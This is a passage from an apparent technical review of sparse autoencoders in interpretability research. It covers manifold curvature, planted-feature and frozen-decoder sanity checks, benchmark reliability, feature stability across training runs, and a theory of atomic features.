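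In real layers, curvature and dimension rise and fall together, so the researchers separated them with 150 synthetic manifolds. For those with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions by itself explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature explained 9%. But curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained with the largest dictionary, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, which makes sense because a sum of a few fixed directions always lies in a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it.

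The name "geometric wall" implies an error that no dictionary could remove, but the evidence for such an error is weaker. Only six of the 68 layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate where the error levels off, and most had just two sizes in common. The larger SAEs had also received different amounts of training. The measurements describe the activations of a whole layer, so they don't show whether a layer is hard because single concepts lie on strongly curved manifolds or because many simple concepts occur together.

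### Features with more than one direction

Several proposals change the SAE instead of repairing its output. Matching-pursuit SAEs replace the single-pass encoder with a search that finds the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. This brings them closer to the procedure in the capture theorem, and they can learn concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Jerpelea and Ananthram object that the subtraction makes features more likely to combine several concepts. With the seven day features, it can also make the search skip one of the nearest days. For the point midway between Monday and Tuesday, the search might pick Monday first. The remainder is closest in direction to Wednesday, so it picks Wednesday next and leaves an error under 1% without activating Tuesday.

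Bilinear autoencoders let a feature depend on products of the activation's coordinates. Such a feature can compute a quantity like x² + y², which is constant around a circle and which no linear feature can express. Temporal SAEs use token order to learn more abstract features that persist through a text. They address how a concept changes over time rather than the curvature of its representation at one layer.

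To handle curvature, the block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replace each single direction with a block of several directions, whose values may be negative. The simplest versions keep the blocks with the largest overall size and set the others to zero. For a circle, one block with two directions is enough. The block's overall size shows how strongly the concept is present, and the balance between its two values gives the position on the circle.

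On synthetic sums of manifolds, the best block for each manifold recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in that manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. MFA, a method that assigns each activation to one region instead of adding several contributions, recovered 38%. The gap between blocks and SAEs is partly due to comparing a whole block with a single feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram made a fairer comparison by grouping the SAE's features first. On their synthetic data, blocks recovered 77% whether or not concepts were correlated, which was 12 percentage points more than the best grouping method without correlations and 18 more with them.

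The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown, so Fel and colleagues asked which method describes them in the fewest bits at a given level of accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits to record which units are active. Specifying which 30 of 3,000 features are on takes about 239 bits, while specifying 10 of 1,000 blocks of three takes only 78. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits for the values, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks still gave shorter descriptions of activations from the vision model DINOv3 than single directions, with the best results at two to four directions per block. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

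Researchers had found separate neurons and SAE features for curved lines at different angles in InceptionV1, an older vision model. One block covered every angle, so the apparent family of detectors could be interpreted as positions on a single manifold.

These results come from vision models, where position, angle and lighting vary continuously, and language may contain fewer concepts of this kind. Blocks also don't fully prevent splitting. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests, some manifolds were divided between two blocks, and which ones were divided changed between training runs. A new selection rule that prevents two overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Fixed block sizes also caused unrelated features to merge, with up to three straight features sharing one block, and every attempt to train blocks of different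 sizes together failed. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on two real vision models, most features were still split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

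## Controls with known answers and random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against them. They can do this with synthetic activations, because they choose the features themselves. For real activations, they instead replace part of the SAE or of the language model with random numbers and check whether the usual scores fall. If the scores barely fall, they are poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

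### Planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test with 3,200 planted features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Every synthetic activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The researchers trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, both matching the data, then looked for planted features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to at least one decoder direction.

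When all the planted features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

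Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features. This matters for discovery because concepts nobody has thought of may well be rare.

The researchers argue that real activations would be even harder because real features are correlated. But their test is harder in one respect, because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap a lot. If 20 features are active with a value of 1, a simple encoder that uses the correct directions would still give about 40 inactive features a value of 1 or more. The same calculation for a dictionary of 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active, gives only about five. TopK's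 success with equal frequencies shows that recovery was possible, but the exact percentages are weak evidence about SAEs on language models. The test is stronger evidence that you can't tell from explained variance whether an SAE has found the right features. This agrees with recovery theorems, which guarantee success only under strict conditions.

### Too few active features

The L0 was correct in that experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, also tested incorrect values. They planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, many of the SAE's features were still correct but others were mixtures of the planted ones, and at an L0 of 5 all of them were mixtures.

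The SAE with an L0 of 5 also reconstructed the data better than the true features did under the same limit (mean squared error of 2.73 versus 4.88). Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing two concepts in one feature. Suppose a model represents umbrellas and rain along two perpendicular directions, and half of the texts about umbrellas also mention rain. Each concept has a value of 1 when present, and the SAE may use only one feature per text. If its umbrella feature points along the umbrella direction, the squared error is 0 on texts without rain and 1 on texts with it, or 0.5 on average. If the feature tilts about 32 degrees toward rain, the errors become 0.28 without rain and 0.11 with it, and the average falls to 0.19. Training will therefore favour the tilted feature,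 which adds some of the rain direction to the reconstruction of every text about umbrellas.

Concepts that rarely occur together cause the opposite error. A feature for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, and steering with it would then push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing steering results, but they didn't test this explanation on those experiments.

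One proposed way to detect a bad L0 without labels is to average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions. Mixing raises this average because mixed features share components. In the example, the cosine between the umbrella and rain features rises from 0 to 0.53. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes on the features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, in one layer of Gemma the average was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average to rule out bad values, not to find the best one. The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that every concept has a single direction. On synthetic manifolds, SAEs did best with fewer active features than a full reconstruction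 would need.

L0 also complicates the study of geometry. Li and colleagues found that features in Gemma that fire on the same texts tend to have similar directions. An L0 that is too low would produce this pattern even if the model represented the concepts at right angles to each other.

### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

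- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values while the encoder trains normally.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random. Training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8).

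The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Where the researchers tried two ways of drawing the random directions, it gives results for the one they used in their main comparison.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature (accuracy) | Probe on five features (accuracy) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
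| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the paper's summary, the restricted versions score 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. The probing score comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the one with a soft-frozen decoder, so no single version did equally well on everything. The version with a frozen encoder did much worse on interpretation, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

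Even so, the small gaps are a problem for the metrics. A high score is evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features only if the score drops a lot when the SAE can't learn them properly. The probing test picks the best of 73,728 features using labelled examples, and in a set that large some features will match a concept by chance.

The editing test has a similar weakness. It swaps feature values between two prompts so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. Training on labeled examples determines which features to swap. The score averages the rates of changing the intended fact and leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527.

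However, the restricted SAEs are less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given true feature, but a feature can be useful without being that close. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. That limit still allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a true feature.

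Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder trainable, and the encoder determines when each feature fires. Probing and automated interpretation use only these firing patterns, so they can give good scores to features whose decoder directions are random. In the version in the table, the random directions were even sampled to match how the activations vary.

Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Because there were only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs performed equally well. In probing with five features, the best restricted SAE in the table misclassified 20.3% of examples, about a third more than the 15.1% for the fully trained SAE.

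This last comparison bears on the researchers' own objection that an SAE may represent concepts with groups of features rather than single ones. They consider the five-feature gap too small to support that view. They also say that their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and on the models before training. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which words activated them.

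In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that these scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can give low scores when the input has no consistent structure.

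A random model still receives consistent input, and its layers can preserve much of it. Suppose an input is a sum of two directions, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

which is again a sum of two directions with the same strengths. An SAE can find those new directions even if W is random. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, but in small experiments these didn't destroy the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full transformer.

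The trained and random models had different features. Those from the random models mostly fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. The researchers measured how widely each feature fired by calculating the entropy of its activation over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features in the trained models fired on many different words but still had accurate descriptions.

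Automated interpretation scores therefore don't distinguish a feature for one word from a feature for an abstract idea. Simon and Zou saw the same split between simple and complex features when they shuffled the weights of a protein model. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs on trained models do learn something more than SAEs on random ones, and they don't claim otherwise.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

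A small gap between two SAEs may also be noise in the test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin ran the one-feature probing test five times on the same SAE, and the scores varied so much that a difference between two single results would have to reach 0.035 to be reliable. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 for the frozen decoder is smaller, although averaging over three runs makes smaller gaps detectable. In a version of the test that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

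Two other measures had worse problems. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are male. It removes the SAE features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and measures whether other classes can still be recognized. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained longer.

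Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. At the standard setting, TPP scores had no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones, and 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect one. Probing scores had rank correlations with this match of mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. But for single planted features, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 with a 16-feature probe, even though their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation or the editing test this way, since both need real language.

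These faults matter most when comparing similar SAEs. The audit compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the synthetic tests show is a poor measure of whether the features are right. Chanin describes the audit as complementary to the experiments with frozen SAEs. The audit gives a second reason for caution about those experiments, because a noisy test can make a trained SAE and a restricted one look equal when they aren't.

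### Concepts in data and units of the model

None of this weakens the finding that surprise predicts clicks on headlines, because the SAE only suggested the concept and wasn't used in the final test. The evidence would be just as strong if the feature had come from an SAE with a frozen decoder. Unreliable SAE metrics don't weaken Goodfire's link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease either, though that link is uncertain because the test group was small.

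For such findings, a comparison with a frozen SAE would instead measure how much the SAE's training contributes to the search. It would be stricter than the comparison with the raw embedding that Movva and colleagues used, because a frozen SAE, like a trained one, offers many sparse candidates.

To show that a feature is a unit the model itself uses, researchers have to change the feature, observe the effect they predicted, and show that a random control doesn't produce the same effect. An accurate description isn't enough, since features from a random transformer can have one. Hoang and colleagues removed nine features for operations such as copying, which lowered accuracy far more than removing random sets of similarly active features. Their control shows that these nine features matter more than others in the dictionary. To test whether the dictionary had to be learned at all, researchers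 would need to repeat the whole selection with a frozen SAE.

The toxic persona feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o would be a good feature to test against a frozen dictionary. Wang and colleagues chose it from millions of features partly for its effect in steering, and a search that large might find some effective directions even in a poor dictionary. If a frozen dictionary produced equally strong and specific effects, the steering results would still show that the model responds to those directions, but not that the SAE had identified the model's own units.

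A very specific prediction partly guards against this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the couplet ended in "habit", as their graph suggested it might. A random change to the activations would be unlikely to produce that ending. The result is good evidence that the model prepares a rhyme in advance, but weaker evidence that these particular features are the units it uses. Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can support much the same account of a mechanism as learned features.

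Claims about geometry also differ in how much they depend on the SAE. The circular arrangement of weekdays doesn't depend on an SAE being right, because it also appears in the activations themselves. If a pattern exists only among decoder directions, researchers need to at least compare SAEs with different L0 values, because a poor choice of L0 can create such a pattern.

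## Whether the same features return in another training run

Besides testing an SAE against frozen or random controls, researchers can train it again with a different random initialization. If a feature is a unit of the language model, it shouldn't depend on how the SAE was initialized.

### Different seeds and different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random starting values, and got substantially different dictionaries. Larger dictionaries seem to differ more. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg retrained SAEs with a second seed and matched features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found a match for 87.0% of features when the dictionary had 4,096 features, but for only 54.5% when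 it had 32,768.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues therefore argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that an SAE's features are not fixed units. One example is feature splitting in the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A smaller dictionary had a feature for San Francisco, while one with 34 million features had separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio.

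*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes feature absorption, in which a broad feature survives but fails to fire on some inputs that fit its description. Peng and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features in which the best feature for words beginning with "a" fires on every test word beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab". A narrower feature for "ab" fires on 87% of the "ab" words.

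### What came back in 96 runs

Comparing two dictionaries shows how many features differ, but not which ones would return in most runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Every SAE received the same activations in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

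On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the runs, but few features were close to that average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

Removing stable features did far more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The experiment removed more unstable features because they fire less often and tend to be weaker. Reconstruction and prediction therefore depend mainly on the stable features, but unstable features may still be useful for discovery, because reconstruction depends little on rare concepts.

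The descriptions of the two groups also differ. Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of the descriptions of stable ones. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

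Reproducibility also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which automated interpretation scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

A feature may fail to return because the second SAE learned no features in that part of the activation space, or because it divided the same space into different directions. For example, a dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the activation (2, 1) exactly with the values 2 and 1. Another dictionary, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), also reconstructs it exactly, with the values 2.2 and 0.4. Both dictionaries span the same plane, although they share no directions.

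In GPT-2, unstable features from different training runs seem to share a region of the representation space. The main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of the variation among another run's unstable features as the other run's own main directions did. But the shared region is large, with an effective dimension 59% to 65% that of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features, so you can infer little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies there.

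Gerasimov and colleagues also showed in synthetic data that crowding is enough to cause instability. When they placed 20 features in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the plane, but the individual features reappeared across training runs only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that crowding may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on HypotheSAEs, argue that a fixed set of features exists despite this variation. Their starting point, or postulate, is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has a large set of directions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, called atoms, and every activation is exactly a sum

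x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

in which at most K of the strengths z are above zero and none is below. In addition, no group of 2K or fewer atoms may be linearly dependent, or close to it. This guarantees that each activation has only one description. If two different lists of K atoms gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K atoms that adds up to zero.

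Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs in the activations, with enough variety in the strengths. Under this assumption, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary that does so with K active features and is the same size as the original must be the original, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features for some activations.

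Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with a vocabulary game. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then have to combine it with a second word, "nosidewalk". They would have as many words as someone who knows "tree" and "sidewalk", but would need longer descriptions.

A real SAE is probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. The recovery theorem covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m features, trained with the right K to nearly the lowest possible error, contains a close match for every atom with

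pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. If frequency falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed in this way grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises. But C is unknown for real activations, so the theory doesn't predict a number that an experiment could contradict.

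The recovery theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, which fails when one concept includes another. Every text about a cat, for example, may also activate an atom for pets. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for such hierarchies, and use pets to explain why broad features might disappear and then return:

- If the SAE can spend only one feature on pets, it learns a mixture of "pet", "cat" and "dog" that fires on all texts about pets.
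- With two features, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". Each text needs only one active feature, but no feature fires on all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and each text then activates two features.

The third solution needs both a larger dictionary and a larger K. An SAE that allows only one active feature per text about pets will still learn the second solution, no matter how many features it has.

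### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested three consequences of the theory: many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different sets of texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets, and large enough dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B embeddings of about 90 million texts.

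The table gives the share of features that have a match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Training was repeated with another seed only for the Gemini model.

| Features | Gemini: match in another run of the same size | Gemini: match in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: match in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

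About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries therefore remained in all five larger ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features simply become narrower as a dictionary grows. In dictionaries with 16,384 features or more, common features were much more likely to remain than rare ones, as the theory predicts. But this could also happen if there were no atoms, since training provides more examples of common features. With 32,768 features, changing only the seed removed almost as many matches as changing the size did.

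The researchers tested the second prediction by training SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of texts. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched from one collection to another, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for PCA directions. One collection contained the other four, which raised the match rate for some pairs, but the figures also include pairs with no data set in common. PCA is a weak baseline here because its directions must all be perpendicular, and when two of them explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both.

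The third test used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, SAEs detected every level best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared and came back as the number of features grew. With 512 features, the feature for words beginning with "a" fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048, it fired on fewer than half of the words in three of the groups, and with 131,072 it fired on at least 93% in every group.

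However, K had also risen from 32 to 128 between those dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues used K = 128 at every size they tested, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the broad feature returned because of the larger K, not the larger dictionary, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding about an L0 that is too low.

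All of these tests used embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. The best direct evidence on the residual stream comes from the 96 runs on GPT-2, and it covers different seeds but not different sizes.

### Ways to get the same dictionary twice

Whether the same features return depends heavily on the design of the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of K.

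| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The two dictionaries for the activation (2, 1) suggest why the L1 penalty helps. TopK scores them equally, because each uses two features and makes no error. The L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose values add up to 2.6 rather than 3. Over a whole data set, the penalty will push the dictionary towards directions close to where most of the activations lie, so the result depends less on chance. However, the L1 penalty gives a worse reconstruction in this comparison.

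More training data also helps recover the same features, even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A feature counted as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of features recovered rose from 2.2% with 5 million training tokens to 28.9% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million.

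Moderately similar features can respond to unrelated topics. In one such pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The reported shares may also be higher than independent runs would give. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random values.

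More data can't remove all of the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data will eventually agree if training finds an optimal dictionary and all optimal dictionaries contain the same features. The guarantee doesn't apply if optimal dictionaries contain different features.

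Another approach is to replace the encoder. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, propose a method called ConSDL, which works roughly as follows:

1. For each activation, search for the feature values that give the lowest reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.
2. Keep the features this selects, and recalculate their values without the penalty, so that it doesn't shrink them.
3. Adjust the decoder directions to reduce the error, with a penalty on features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

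Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two vision models and two small language models, using three seeds for each setting. ConSDL's matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the values of its matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of the six designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure. Simple classifiers using one or five ConSDL features worked about as well as those using features from the better SAEs. The search makes training require more compute, and they have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

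Their experiments also show that duplicate features can inflate a consistency score. Without the penalty in the third step, the decoder directions agreed better between seeds, but thousands of the 12,288 features were near copies of one another. When a direction is easily learned, all of its copies will match a feature in the next run. Choi and colleagues found many duplicates in ReLU SAEs too, so duplicates may account for some of the stability of the ReLU SAE in the table.

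Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced an earlier remedy in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). It requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which leaves fewer solutions that different runs can reach. The original tests used vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations, they could not get a competitive reconstruction.

They had more success combining runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that returned most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. It also scored slightly better on one-feature probing and automated interpretation, and slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features. The method requires training several SAEs to get one, and selecting for stability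 may discard rare features that researchers need when searching for unknown concepts.

### Atoms or manifolds

If the atomic theory is right, dictionaries disagree because an SAE that is too small or allows too few active features has to merge some atoms, and a better SAE would separate them. If a concept instead lies on a manifold, many sets of directions can describe it equally well, and runs may keep disagreeing however large the dictionary is.

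The two accounts can't both be right about the same concept. Seven directions in one plane are linearly dependent, so the postulate rules out a dictionary that covers a flat circle of weekdays with one feature per day. Peng and colleagues argue that shapes can come from atoms that have unrelated directions but tend to be active together. If "late on Monday" activates perpendicular atoms for Monday and Tuesday, and the other days follow the same pattern, PCA will show the days in a circle, much as a circle follows from the co-occurrence scores of the four seasons.

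One difference is the number of dimensions, since seven separate atoms span seven dimensions and a flat circle spans only two. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten character-count features tile a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. This favours the manifold account, because the ten directions are probably too close to linearly dependent to be atoms.

The match rates are less decisive, because features spaced evenly around a circle can pass the 0.7 cosine threshold even when two runs place them at different angles. Suppose two SAEs each place seven evenly spaced features on the same circle, but start at different angles. Each feature is within 25.7 degrees of its nearest counterpart, so every cosine is at least 0.90 and all seven count as stable. Even with four features each, the largest possible gap is 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.71 and still passes.

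Comparing when features fire is a stricter test than comparing their cosines. If each of the seven features fires at a constant value on its own seventh of the circle, and the second set is shifted by half a step, the correlation between nearest features is only 0.42. Peng and colleagues also matched features this way, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features still had matches in every larger dictionary. This is better evidence for atoms than the cosines, but nobody knows how many of these features belong to concepts that vary continuously.

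ConSDL gives some evidence against the atomic theory. In a small dictionary for the vision model CLIP, it learned a broad feature for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six related features replaced it, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. In ReLU and TopK SAEs, the broad feature remained almost unchanged. In this example, then, ConSDL was less consistent than the SAEs across dictionary sizes, although it is the most consistent across seeds. If Peng and colleagues replied that the broad feature was a mixture of atoms, they would need a way to tell a mixture from an atom before a larger dictionary splits it.

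A more direct test would use a concept that seems to lie on a curve in the residual stream, such as position in a line of text. Researchers could train SAEs of increasing size on activations that vary with this concept, using several seeds and enough active features. If the concept consists of atoms, the number of features for it should stop growing, and each should fire on the same range of positions in every run. If it is a manifold, the ranges should shift between runs, and larger SAEs that tile the curve should keep dividing it more finely.
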